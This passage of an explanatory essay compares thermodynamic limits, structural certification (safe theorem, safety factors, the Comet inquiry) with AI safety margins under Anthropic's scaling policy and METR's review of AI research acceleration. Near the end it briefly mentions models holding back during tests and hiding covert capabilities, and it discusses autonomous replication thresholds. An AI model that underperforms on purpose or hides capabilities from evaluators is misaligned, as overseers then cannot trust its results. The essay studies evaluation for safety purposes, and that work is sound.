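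At the shortest delay, 1.1 milliseconds, the particle was in the chosen region in 5.9% of measurements, so the measurements gave an average of 0.22 nats of information per cycle (one bit is 0.69 nats). The particle gained 0.062 kT more free energy per cycle than the work done on it. The generalised law allows up to 0.22 kT, so the demon converted 28% of its information into energy.

Toyabe and colleagues also tested a more demanding relation. Without feedback, the average of exp[(ΔF − W)/kT] over many cycles should be exactly 1, a result called the Jarzynski equation. With feedback, the average should equal a number they measured separately by running the cycles in reverse. The two values agreed over a wide range of delays, while the Jarzynski equation failed.

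The laboratory had no net energy gain. The demon included a computer, and if that computer drew 100 watts, it used more than 10²² times as much energy as the particle gained. The experiment tested very precisely how much energy the particle could gain through the use of information, but it could not show that the minimum energy needed to run a demon is kT ln 2 per bit.

Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested Landauer's limit in 2012 by measuring the heat released when a bit is erased. They stored the bit in the position of a glass bead, about two micrometres across, held by a laser in one of two neighbouring traps. To erase it, they lowered the barrier between the traps and tilted the energy landscape so that the bead ended up on the same side wherever it had started. The average heat released fell as they worked more slowly and levelled off at about kT ln 2. This agrees with Landauer's limit,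 though a test of one procedure cannot rule out another that releases less heat. *Energetic cost of feedback control* (2022) cites later demons, including a Szilard engine that uses a single electron and a refrigerator on a chip.

### The same limit for controllers

A thermostat also measures a system and acts on the result. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on every such controller that closely resembles Sagawa and Ueda's. Their entropy, H, measures uncertainty about a system's state in bits, and the limit is

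ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I

The left side is the reduction in uncertainty that a controller can achieve when it observes the system. ΔH(open) is the largest reduction it could achieve without observing the system, and I is the information it gathers. Each bit of information therefore lets the controller reduce uncertainty by at most one extra bit.

Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. Without looking, the controller cannot reduce the uncertainty, because flipping an unknown switch leaves it unknown. A perfect sensor supplies one bit of information, and the controller can ensure the switch ends up off by flipping it only when it is on. A sensor that is right 90% of the time supplies 0.53 bits. The switch then ends up off 90% of the time, which reduces the uncertainty by the same 0.53 bits.

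In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow. If every action available to the controller lets uncertainty double at each step, the controller must gather at least one bit of information per step to keep the uncertainty constant. If its sensor supplies less, the uncertainty will grow no matter how cleverly the controller chooses its actions.

Such a limit could be useful to people who oversee complicated machines, but it has two gaps. First, some actions bring many states to the same outcome without any observation. Cutting the power to a motor stops it whatever its speed, although the motor's energy must still become heat. Second, a controller can hold a system very precisely in a dangerous state, so low uncertainty does not guarantee safety. Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit entropy only as a prerequisite for control. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach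 to the study of control systems*, leaves controllers with memory, learning and adaptation to future work. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg have since extended the analysis from entropy to a broader class of costs.

### A variable left off the list

The physicist E. T. Jaynes described a trickster who needs only an unusual piston, not the superhuman senses of Maxwell's demon. *The Gibbs Paradox* (Jaynes, 1992) starts from a puzzle about mixing. When two different gases mix, entropy rises by an amount that does not depend on how similar they are, but when two samples of the same gas mix, it does not rise at all. In Jaynes's explanation, which he traces to work J. Willard Gibbs published in the 1870s, entropy belongs to a state as described by a few chosen variables, not to the detailed arrangement of the molecules.

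To illustrate this, Jaynes imagines that argon is really two gases, A1 and A2, which behave identically in every experiment that anyone can do today. Physicists say that mixing two samples of argon leaves the entropy unchanged, and all their measurements are consistent with this. Then someone discovers a material, Whifnium, that lets A2 through but not A1. A second material, Whafnium, does the opposite.

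Suppose a box at 300 K has one mole of A1 on the left and one mole of A2 on the right. The trickster can use a piston of each material, so that each gas pushes its own piston as it expands into the whole box. Together the gases do about 3,500 joules of work, enough to lift a 70 kg person five metres. The energy comes from the surroundings as heat.

To an observer who doesn't know that there are two kinds of argon, the process appears to violate the second law. The argon has the same temperature, pressure and energy as before, while the surroundings have lost 3,500 joules of heat, all of which has become work. An observer who knows about the two kinds sees no violation, because mixing raised the entropy of the argon by 11.5 joules per kelvin, the same amount that the surroundings lost. The trickster also cannot repeat the process with the same argon, because separating the two gases again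 would take at least 3,500 joules.

Jaynes concludes that the second law means nobody can reproducibly lower entropy "by manipulating the macrovariables" that define the state, though a decrease is still possible in principle. Even the informed observer could still see an apparent violation, since A2 might itself be a mixture that a third person knows how to separate. Jaynes thought that any physical system has more large-scale variables than people observe or control. His materials are fictional, but he noted that the discovery of isotopes nearly made the story true.

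Some physicists dislike this view because it seems to make entropy subjective. Jaynes replied that the number of fish a person can catch is an objective fact, although it depends on how much that person knows about fish. The work that someone can extract from argon is also measurable, though it depends on which pistons they have. McGlynn (2025) recommends Jaynes's approach to physics teachers, and *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle* (2026) also interprets entropy as a measure of ignorance.

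The old law remains correct for anyone who uses only the old variables. An engineer with ordinary pistons can still treat argon as one gas after the discovery of Whifnium. The guarantee fails only against people who can control the omitted variable, so anyone who relies on it has to ask what other people can control as well as what the instruments measure. The same question arises when attackers choose the inputs to an AI model.

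Jaynes thought his argument should increase confidence in the second law, because an experimenter who sees an apparent violation knows to look for a missing variable. That is good advice in a laboratory, where the discrepancy is a few kilojoules and the wider law still accounts for them. Someone who relies on a law for safety would need to find the missing variable before the trickster does.

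## How do engineers certify a structure from tested properties?

The second law of thermodynamics limits every engine, whatever its material, but no comparable law sets how much a beam can carry, because that depends on the metal. Engineers therefore break samples of the metal in a laboratory and use the results to calculate how a much larger structure will behave.

### From a sample to a structure

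A testing machine grips a small metal bar, called a coupon, and pulls it until it breaks. Suppose a steel coupon has a cross-section of 100 square millimetres and the machine pulls it with 10,000 newtons, about the weight of a tonne. The stress is the force divided by the area, here 100 newtons per square millimetre, or 100 megapascals (MPa). The strain is the stretch divided by the original length. At this stress the strain of steel is about 0.0005, so a coupon 100 mm long stretches by about 0.05 mm.

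Up to a point, strain rises in proportion to stress:

stress = E × strain

E is the stiffness, about 200,000 MPa for steel and 70,000 MPa for aluminium. The bar springs back if the machine releases it. Ordinary structural steel yields at about 250 MPa, and beyond that some of the stretch is permanent, but the bar is still far from breaking. As Caprani explains to engineering students in *Plastic Analysis*, mild steel can often sustain strains more than a hundred times its strain at yield. This property is called ductility.

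Force and stretch depend on the size of the bar, but stress and strain do not. A ten-metre steel rod at the same stress has the same strain, so it stretches by 5 mm. The calculation requires that the rod and the coupon are the same metal and that the coupon is large enough to average over the metal's crystal grains. It also leaves out everything the coupon lacks, such as rivets, welds and corners.

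### Allowing for weak metal

Test pieces of the same alloy vary in strength. If aircraft designers used the average, about half the metal they bought would be weaker than they had assumed. US rules for airliners, in the eCFR's *Material strength properties and material design values*, therefore require lower values. If the failure of a single member would make a component lose its structural integrity, designers must use the A-basis value, a strength that 99% of the material exceeds, with 95% confidence. If other members could safely take over the load, designers can use the B-basis value, which 90% of the material exceeds, again with 95% confidence.

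The 95% confidence level allows for bad luck in choosing the coupons. If an engineer tests n coupons and takes the lowest result as the A-basis value, that value is too high only if every coupon came from the strongest 99% of the metal, which has a probability of 0.99ⁿ. This probability falls below 5% at 299 coupons. For a B-basis value, the probability is 0.9ⁿ, so 29 coupons are enough. Engineers can use fewer if they assume that strengths follow a bell curve, but the result then depends on whether the curve fits the weakest metal, which they have rarely tested.

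Both values also depend on the metal in the aircraft resembling the metal tested in the laboratory. The US rules reproduced in FAA (2024) require materials to meet approved specifications that ensure they have the strength assumed in the design. Designers must also allow for temperature and moisture where these matter. They may use a higher strength if they test a specimen of each item before use, because they then have data on that item as well as on the alloy.

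Manufacturers seldom need to derive A and B values themselves. For decades they took the values from a US military handbook. The FAA's *Revised Requirement for Material Strength Properties and Design Values for Transport Airplanes* (2003) accepts such values without further statistical analysis, and includes an estimate that this saves at least $100,000 each time a manufacturer certifies a new aircraft.

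### Why nobody can calculate the real forces

An engineer who knows the strength of the metal still has to find the forces on it. In *The Structural Engineer's View of Ancient Buildings*, Jacques Heyman (2018) uses a restaurant table to explain why this is harder than it looks.

If a table has three legs, the conditions for balance give three equations, which determine the three leg forces. A fourth leg adds an unknown but no equation. Engineers can supply the missing information by calculating how the table and floor deform, and then use a computer to find the force in each leg. But this calculation is based on all four legs touching a rigid floor. On a real pavement the table rocks, so one leg carries nothing, and a slight push may change which leg that is.

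The same problem affects steel frames and cathedrals. Builders never put the footings at exactly the intended levels, and the ground then settles by unknown amounts. Even small errors can greatly change how a frame distributes its load. Heyman concludes that a structure has no "calculable actual state", although building codes are written as if it did.

### The safe theorem

Engineers can certify the structure anyway because of the lower-bound theorem of plasticity, also called the safe theorem. If they can find any set of internal forces that balances the loads without exceeding yield anywhere, the structure will not collapse under those loads. The forces they find do not have to be the real ones. Haukaas (2024) points out in *Plastic Capacity Analysis by Hand* that a strength calculated this way is either correct or too low.

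Consider a steel beam six metres long, with both ends built into walls and a load spread evenly along it. The bending moment measures how strongly the load bends the beam at each point. Suppose that every cross-section can resist a moment of up to 90 kilonewton-metres. At that moment the steel has yielded through its full depth, and the beam turns there like a stiff hinge. For the forces to balance,

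M(end) + M(middle) = wL²/8

where w is the load per metre and L is the length. With L = 6, the right-hand side is 4.5w. This single equation has two unknown moments, so it does not show how the beam divides the work between its ends and its middle. An engineer can simply assume a division:

| Assumption | Moment at each end | Moment in the middle | Load shown to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ends turn freely | 0 | 90 | 20 kN per metre |
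| The walls are rigid and the beam is elastic | 90 | 45 | 30 kN per metre |
| The beam yields at both ends and in the middle | 90 | 90 | 40 kN per metre |

The beam actually collapses at 40 kN per metre, even if the walls hold its ends a little loosely. An engineer who makes the most cautious assumption wastes steel but does not endanger anyone.

The theorem works because collapse takes energy. To collapse, the beam must yield at both ends and in the middle, folding into a shallow V. If each half tilts by a small angle θ, each end turns by θ and the middle by 2θ, so yielding absorbs 90 × 4θ = 360θ kilojoules. A load of w kN per metre sinks 1.5θ metres on average, releasing 9wθ kilojoules. At 30 kN per metre this is 270θ, so the load cannot fold the beam. At 40 kN per metre it is 360θ, which is just enough.

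The general proof has the same form. Because the assumed forces balance the load, the energy the load releases in any collapsing movement equals the energy those forces would absorb. If those forces are below yield everywhere, real yielding would absorb more energy than the load releases, so the load cannot cause the collapse.

Heyman pairs this with an "unsafe theorem". If an engineer instead guesses how the structure will collapse, the calculated collapse load is either correct or too high. The largest load shown to be safe equals the smallest load that would cause collapse, so the answer of 40 is exact.

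British researchers in Bristol and Cambridge investigated plastic design from 1936, and by 1948 the British standard permitted it for steel, according to *Establishment of plastic design in the UK*. Heyman later applied it to masonry. A stone arch is safe if the engineer can draw a line of thrust, the path along which the compressive force travels, that stays inside the stone. The engineer cannot determine the actual thrust in a cathedral's flying buttress, but can calculate the minimum thrust the buttress needs to stand.

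The theorem comes close to what many AI researchers want, because it gives a firm guarantee about a system whose internal state nobody knows. But it relies on two properties of the structure that engineers have to establish separately.

### Ductility and buckling

Suppose three identical rods hold up a rigid bar, and a load of 24 kilonewtons hangs from the bar. Each rod can bear 10 kilonewtons. A force of 8 kilonewtons in each rod would balance the load, so the theorem implies that the structure is safe.

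Now suppose the middle rod is slightly too short, so it takes most of the load at first. If the rods are ductile steel, the middle one yields at 10 kilonewtons and stretches without losing strength until the outer rods carry 7 each. If the rods are glass, the middle one snaps at 10, and the outer rods snap too because each would have to carry 12. The strengths and the calculation are the same in both cases, but only the steel structure stands. Caprani quotes the Dublin professor Sean de Courcy, who used to say that "a structure only collapses when it has exhausted all means of standing". That is true only if the structure's parts keep their strength while the load moves elsewhere. Heyman therefore excludes glass, as well as cast iron, which witnesses blamed for the deadly boiler explosion at Norwich.

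The other requirement is that nothing buckles. A steel ruler 30 cm long, 25 mm wide and 1 mm thick can withstand a pull of about 6,250 newtons before it yields at 250 MPa. If someone pushes on its ends, it bows sideways at about 46 newtons. Buckling depends on stiffness and shape rather than yield strength, so engineers still need elastic calculations to check for it. The textbook *Structural and Stress Analysis* adds that the theorems hold only if the structure moves too little to change how the loads act on it.

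The theorem's foundations are less secure for masonry. Bagi (2014) notes in *When the Safe Theorem Fails* that engineers have applied it successfully to a vast number of problems, even though neither Heyman nor his predecessor Kooharian gave a precise proof for stone structures. Heyman's version assumes, for example, that the stones do not slide over one another.

A similar theorem for neural networks would require a property like ductility, so that a part pushed past its limit would keep doing its share of the computation. It is not obvious that networks have such a property.

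### Testing larger and larger pieces

A coupon has no joints or windows, so manufacturers then test larger pieces. They usually start with details such as a riveted joint or a panel with a hole, then test a section of a wing or cabin, and finally a complete aircraft structure. US rules require tests of every questionable design detail.

Larger specimens can fail in ways that smaller ones cannot. They also cost more, so manufacturers test fewer of them. A manufacturer may break hundreds of coupons to establish an alloy's strength, but only one or two complete structures. Results from complete structures are therefore the least certain statistically, even though those tests are the most realistic.

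### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner to carry passengers, shows how a test of a large piece of a structure can mislead. The Comet cruised above 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners of the time. Its cabin pressure exceeded the outside pressure by 0.57 bar, about 50% more than usual. Every flight pressurized and depressurized the cabin, and such repeated loading can crack metal at stresses it could easily bear once. Engineers had studied this effect, called fatigue, for a century.

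According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), de Havilland tested window panels about three feet square and two large cabin sections. British rules required a cabin to show no permanent deformation at one and a third times the working pressure, but de Havilland tested its sections at twice the working pressure. The company, the regulator and other experts believed that a cabin that survived this test would not fail from fatigue in service.

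By 1953 engineers had begun to doubt that strength tests were enough, so de Havilland repeatedly inflated the Comet's front section to about its working pressure. It withstood 18,000 inflations before a crack at the corner of a window ended the test. The company expected each Comet to make about 10,000 flights in its life, so the margin looked ample.

On 10 January 1954 the Comet G-ALYP broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline suspended its Comet services, and a committee looked into possible causes and thought fire was the most likely. De Havilland's designers did not suspect the cabin, because they believed the 18,000 inflations had removed any doubt about it. Comets returned to service on 23 March, and sixteen days later G-ALYY crashed near Naples.

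Government researchers at Farnborough then put a third Comet, G-ALYU, in a tank of water and pumped more water in and out of the cabin to simulate the pressure changes of repeated flights. They used water because a cabin full of compressed air would have burst like a 500-pound bomb. G-ALYU's cabin also failed at the corner of a window.

| Comet cabin | Pressurisations before failure |
|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | 18,000, after about 30 at higher pressures |
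| G-ALYU, in the tank | 3,060, of which 1,230 were real flights |
| G-ALYP, near Elba | 1,290 |
| G-ALYY, near Naples | 900 |

Recovered wreckage showed that fatigue had burst G-ALYP's cabin. The researchers thought the same had happened to G-ALYY, but too little of it was found for them to be certain.

The test section probably lasted so long because de Havilland had already overloaded it. Measurements on G-ALYU implied a stress of about 300 MPa at the edge of the window at working pressure. Doubling the pressure would have doubled this to 600 MPa if the metal had stayed elastic, but the alloy breaks at about 450 MPa. The metal at the corner must therefore have stretched permanently. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal sprang back and compressed the stretched spot. This compression offset part of the tension from later inflations, so the peak stress there was lower than in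 a new cabin. G-ALYU had never been pressurized to more than one and a third times its working pressure, so its windows had no such protection.

The court called this "at any rate a partial explanation" and acknowledged that nobody could prove it directly. The test section also differed from a real cabin in having a stiff wall across its open end, near the windows that mattered. The court could not say whether the wall made the section stronger or weaker.

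Chance may have contributed too. The court's advisers expected the lives of nominally identical structures to vary by a factor of at least nine at such high stresses. If the test section was among the strongest, the weakest Comets might have failed after about 2,000 flights. Both lost aircraft had made fewer flights than that, so variation of this size would not explain the accidents by itself. Walter Tye, the regulator's chief technical officer, doubted that two aircraft would both fail after about a third of G-ALYU's life, but he could not suggest another cause.

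The Comet also shows a limit of the safe theorem. Because ductile metal yields and passes on its load, engineers can ignore small areas of high stress when they calculate the load that causes collapse, but fatigue begins in those areas. De Havilland had estimated a stress of about 190 MPa near the window corners, averaged over two or three inches. That average was reasonable for predicting whether the cabin would burst at once, but far too low for predicting how many flights the cabin would survive.

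The court suggested that de Havilland would probably need to test two complete cabins, one for strength and one for fatigue. According to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, British rules soon required a fatigue test on a complete cabin "which has not been used previously for strength test work". AI developers who evaluate one version of a model and release another with different training risk the same mistake as engineers who fatigue-test a cabin already used for strength tests.

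### What engineers still need to know about the metal

Engineers do use some microscopic knowledge. An alloy's chemistry and heat treatment affect its strength, so controlling them helps ensure that the next batch matches the tested coupons. The type of metal also affects fatigue. Steel can withstand a low enough repeated stress indefinitely, but aluminium alloys generally have no such limit, so an aluminium cabin has a finite life even if the stresses on it are low.

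Engineers have to consider each crack individually. De Havilland's workers drilled holes a sixteenth of an inch across at the ends of small manufacturing cracks to stop them from spreading. This was standard practice and generally worked where stresses were low, but the company wrongly believed that stresses were low around the windows. Engineers now also measure how fast cracks grow under repeated loads, and schedule inspections to find them in time. For many metals, this growth follows a phenomenological law, like the steam formula: the growth per cycle rises roughly as the cube of the stress, so doubling the stress makes a crack of a given length grow about eight times as fast.

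The central number in a fatigue certificate is the stress a material can bear for a given number of cycles. The court's advisers wrote that only experiment can determine it. They thought there was still much to learn about the physics of fatigue, but they had no doubts about the principles of design.

A. J. Murphy, a professor of metallurgy who gave evidence to the inquiry, thought it unnecessary to find the "last final speck" that had started the crack. He advised designers to lower the general stress so that the small flaws of ordinary manufacturing would not matter. If they kept the stress high, he said, they would have to guard against even minute variations.

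## What does a safety factor protect against, and can an AI system have one?

Lowering the general stress, as Murphy advised, leaves a margin. Engineers express such a margin as a safety factor, the ratio of the load a structure can bear to the load its designers expect. The Norwich committee's limit on boiler pressure, a sixth of the calculated strength, amounts to a safety factor of 6.

Airliners have a much smaller safety factor, normally 1.5 under section 25.303 of the US aviation regulations. Designers work out the limit load, which is the largest load they expect in service, for example in a violent gust. The structure must carry the limit load without harmful permanent deformation, and 1.5 times that load for at least three seconds without failing. Extra metal makes the aircraft burn more fuel on every flight, so regulators combine a modest factor with cautious estimates of material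 strength and regular inspections.

Manufacturers can check the factor by loading a complete airframe. In 2006 the wing of an Airbus A380 broke in such a test at about 1.45 times its limit load. Airbus learned from the break roughly how much strength the wing lacked and where to add it.

### The same factor with eighty times the risk

Suppose a factory makes steel hangers with an average strength of 300 kilonewtons and a standard deviation of 30. The loads on them average 150 kilonewtons, with a standard deviation of 25. The safety factor, average strength divided by average load, is 2.

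A hanger fails if its load exceeds its strength, so the risk depends on the difference between the two. That difference averages 150. If strength and load vary independently, its standard deviation is √(30² + 25²), or about 39. The reliability index, β, is the average difference divided by this deviation:

β = (300 − 150)/√(30² + 25²) ≈ 3.84

If both quantities follow bell curves, the load exceeds the strength in about 6 cases out of 100,000. If the standard deviation of the loads then rises from 25 to 50 while the averages stay the same, the factor is still 2, but the index drops to 2.57 and about 5 hangers in 1,000 fail, roughly 80 times as many as before. To restore the original index, the factory would have to raise the average strength to about 374, a factor of 2.5.

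Modern building codes therefore split the margin into partial factors, one for each source of uncertainty. Under the European codes, designers typically multiply a building's own weight by 1.35 and variable loads, such as crowds, by 1.5. They divide the strength of concrete by 1.5 but the strength of reinforcing steel by only 1.15, because steel from a mill varies less than concrete poured on site. For ordinary buildings, the target is a reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years, or about 7 failures in 100,000.

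These small probabilities depend on the far ends of the curves, where engineers have few measurements. If the loads on the original hangers follow a lognormal curve with the same average and standard deviation but a longer upper tail, failures become three to four times as common. A few hundred load measurements might not reveal which curve is right.

### What the probability leaves out

If the index describes risk better than the factor does, engineers could drop safety factors and design directly for a target probability. Neelke Doorn and Sven Ove Hansson, philosophers who study engineering risk, considered this in *Should Probabilistic Design Replace Safety Factors?* (2011). They list five things that safety factors protect against:

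- loads higher than anyone foresaw;
- material weaker than anyone foresaw;
- errors in the theory of how the structure fails;
- failure mechanisms that nobody knows about;
- human error, for example in the design.

Engineers can often estimate probabilities for the loads and the material, but seldom for the other three. A calculated failure rate of 6 in 100,000 therefore holds only if the theory is right and nobody has made a mistake. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance that the designers have overlooked something that will bring the hanger down is about 16 times the calculated risk.

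Doorn and Hansson conclude that engineers need both probabilistic analysis and safety factors. Probabilities help engineers compare designs and decide which weakness to fix first, but in most applications these probabilities are not objective frequencies of failure. A safety factor gives some protection against dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

How much a safety factor protects depends on the danger. Extra strength helps when an unforeseen cause raises the load or weakens the metal. It would not have kept the lids of SharkNinja's cookers shut, and the Comet's large margin against bursting did not protect it from fatigue.

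### How success wears a margin down

The engineer and historian Henry Petroski argued in *To Engineer Is Human* (1985) and *Design Paradigms* (1994) that a run of successes makes failure more likely. A standing bridge shows that its safety margin was sufficient, but not how much of that margin was left. Designers who see many similar bridges stand come to think the margin is excessive, and make the next ones longer, lighter and cheaper. Eventually the bridges reach a size at which an effect that was negligible in the early ones becomes critical, and by then few designers remember the assumptions behind the first designs.

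Petroski drew on work by Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker, who noticed that major bridge failures had come about thirty years apart: the Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940 and Milford Haven in 1970. Five collapses are too few to establish a cycle, but the mechanism is more convincing, because engineers learn little about a structure's margin from its success. If a hundred of the riskier hangers above go into service, there is about a 60% chance that none fails, in which case their owners would have no reason to think them worse than the safer kind.

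An AI company that has released several models without a disaster may be similarly tempted to conclude that its precautions were excessive, but its record would be the same if the last model had been barely safe.

### A buffer of computing power

The AI company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once set itself a numerical margin. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with stricter safeguards than the one before, and placed the company's models of the time at level 2. A model would need level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities were about to outstrip the safeguards in place.

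A developer needs warning before it can pause, and Anthropic measured that warning in effective compute. Compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Effective compute is roughly the amount of arithmetic that the same training would have taken without improvements in method. If a developer does three times as much arithmetic with methods that are twice as efficient, effective compute rises sixfold.

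Anthropic designed its tests to trigger somewhat below the capabilities it was worried about, and "aimed to set the size of our safety buffer to 6x". It would repeat the tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, even during training, and at least every three months. If a model fell just short of triggering the tests, its effective compute could be up to 4 times as large by the next round. The danger would begin at 6 times if the buffer was correct, which leaves a factor of 6/4, or 1.5.

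This matches the aircraft factor only by coincidence. Regulators apply 1.5 to a load that should rarely occur, whereas AI developers deliberately increase effective compute every year. In a later version of the policy, Anthropic uses ninefold growth in a year as an illustration. At that rate, developers would use up a factor of 1.5 in about ten weeks and the sixfold buffer in about ten months.

### What replaced the buffer

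Anthropic kept the 6x buffer requirement for thirteen months. In October 2024, it reported in a review of its own compliance that its tests in one domain "were not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer". Because its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It had also finished one round of tests three days late.

The second version of the policy, which took effect that month, dropped the 6x figure and required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each dangerous threshold, with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change the results. It kept the fourfold interval for comprehensive assessments but extended the time limit from three months to six, because the shorter limit had left teams too little time for thorough testing. According to the changelog in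 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict confidently the precise buffer needed, and a numerical buffer remained "an aspirational goal".

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The policy now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone.

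Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, has neither a compute buffer nor a compute interval for tests. It requires Anthropic to publish a report every three to six months on its models' capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. The company must also publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Anthropic commits to delaying development only in particular competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead, but says it may pause in others.

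The one remaining numerical limit concerns how fast capabilities improve. Anthropic counts AI research as dramatically accelerated if it observes or expects capabilities to improve at double the previous rate, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and further acceleration seems likely. If effective compute had been growing ninefold a year, double the rate would mean 81-fold growth a year.

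In autumn 2026, Anthropic was so close to this limit that the measurement error was larger than the remaining distance. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the company for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that scores on a broad index of capabilities had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the limit of 2 was well inside it.

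Informed readers disagreed about when Anthropic reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic had crossed it by early November. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models rather than its observations of current ones.

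A developer can keep a margin by acting on forecasts, because benchmark scores appear only after the research that produced them. Anthropic admitted in the same series of filings that it had once failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it happened. But outsiders cannot check such a margin without seeing the forecasts, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

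### The European safety margin

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses the engineers' term "safety margin." The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, requires signatories to define in advance what level of each systemic risk they will accept, and to include a safety margin when they judge whether a model meets that standard.

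The margin has to suit the risk and account for three sources of uncertainty. The model may gain capabilities after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong, for instance because the testers failed to draw out what the model could do. People may get around the safeguards, or the safeguards may stop working.

This resembles a list of partial factors without the numbers. The Code doesn't specify the margin's size, its unit or how to calculate it, so two developers could sign it and keep very different margins against the same danger. But it does make them consider each uncertainty separately, and a reviewer of their reasoning can ask how much of the margin covers each one.

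### Load, response and breaking point

Engineers can put a number on a structure's safety margin because they can measure the load in fixed units, know how the structure responds as the load grows, and have measured where it breaks. AI developers have trouble with all three.

A newton of load is the same on every rod, but effective compute is harder to measure. Its unit is the arithmetic operation, which nobody can count directly once training methods change. In 2023 Anthropic proposed tracking effective compute through a model's capabilities, for example by measuring its loss on test data. A developer can then calculate how much extra compute would have produced the same fall in loss with the old methods. But equal falls in loss may not mean equal gains in dangerous skills. Training a finished model to use a web browser or run programs could make it much more useful to a criminal without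 lowering its loss on text. To catch improvements of this kind, Anthropic's policy scheduled tests every three months as well as by effective compute.

Developers can count compute, but it would have been a worse guide to the recent acceleration. The Indian Express reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration and attributed most of it to AI's contribution to research.

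A safety factor means little unless the system responds steadily as the load increases. Below the yield point, 10% more load on a steel rod produces 10% more stress, so measurements at half the limit are informative about the rest. An AI model's capabilities can behave differently. Suppose a dangerous task has ten steps and a model must get all of them right. If it succeeds at each step 70% of the time, it completes the whole task in about 3% of attempts. If its success rate at each step rises to 95%, it completes the task 60% of the time. A test that records only completed tasks would show a steep rise from almost nothing, although the success rate at each step had grown by about a third. A test of single steps would give earlier warning, if the testers knew which steps mattered.

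People disagree about how well developers can predict such rises from smaller models, and Anthropic's own statements vary. In 2024 Anthropic thought the missing buffer posed minimal risk because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says that one limitation of its safety argument is that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

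The breaking point is the hardest part of a safety factor to determine for an AI system. Airbus could load a wing until it broke, but nobody can responsibly train more and more capable models until one causes a catastrophe, so developers set thresholds by judgement. In 2023 Anthropic defined early signs of autonomous replication as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. A year later it decided that abilities at that level did not require level 3 safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further testing. That decision may well have been right, but Anthropic changed the threshold on the basis of argument, without having observed a failure above or below it.

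Some experiments come closer to a measurement. Anthropic's 2023 policy suggested comparing how well two groups of people complete a harmful task, one with a model's help and one without. Such a trial would measure how much the model adds to people's abilities in a laboratory, but someone must still estimate how much added ability would lead to a catastrophe in the real world.

An AI developer can keep a design margin by stopping well short of a level it considers dangerous. It cannot yet give that margin a safety factor comparable to an aircraft's. Nobody knows where the danger begins, so even a factor of 6 would be applied to a guess and would not help much. Nor does anyone know whether equal steps on the measurement scale bring equal increases in danger.

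### Abilities that the tests miss

Engineers can measure a material's strength by breaking a sample of it, but when an AI model fails a test, the testers learn only that it failed with the methods they tried. They may draw out more capability with better instructions, more attempts or access to tools, a process AI researchers call elicitation. Test results are therefore lower bounds on capability, and they tend to err in the dangerous direction by underestimating it. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that it was not possible to place a true upper bound on what a generative model can do.

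Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts. A tester who lets it try once will probably record a failure. An attacker who lets it try 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent, and can use that success if it is easy to recognise. Testers can imitate the attacker by generating many answers and choosing the best one, a technique called best-of-N. In its 2024 review, Anthropic reported that some of its tests had lacked such basic techniques, but thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models.

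A model can also gain abilities after the tests. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and three colleagues surveyed ways of improving finished models, including better prompts, tools and additional training. They estimated that most of the techniques improved benchmark performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. The additional training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These gains apply to particular benchmarks and do not simply multiply together, but a single good technique could use up most or all of a sixfold buffer without another large training run.

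Anthropic's first policy counted a model as dangerous if anyone could make it so with the best known techniques for less than 1% of its training cost. This rule covered techniques known at the time of the tests, while the buffer and the retests every three months had to cover techniques invented later. In 2024 Anthropic replaced the 1% figure with a general requirement to match the effort it expected from adversaries.

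Engineers would estimate the spread of such errors and set a partial factor to cover it. Developers could begin to do the same by retesting old models with new techniques and recording how far the original results fell short. With enough cases, they could estimate the typical shortfall and perhaps the worst in twenty cases. The estimate would still depend on future techniques resembling past ones and on models not holding back during tests. Anthropic says another limitation of its 2026 risk assessment is that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

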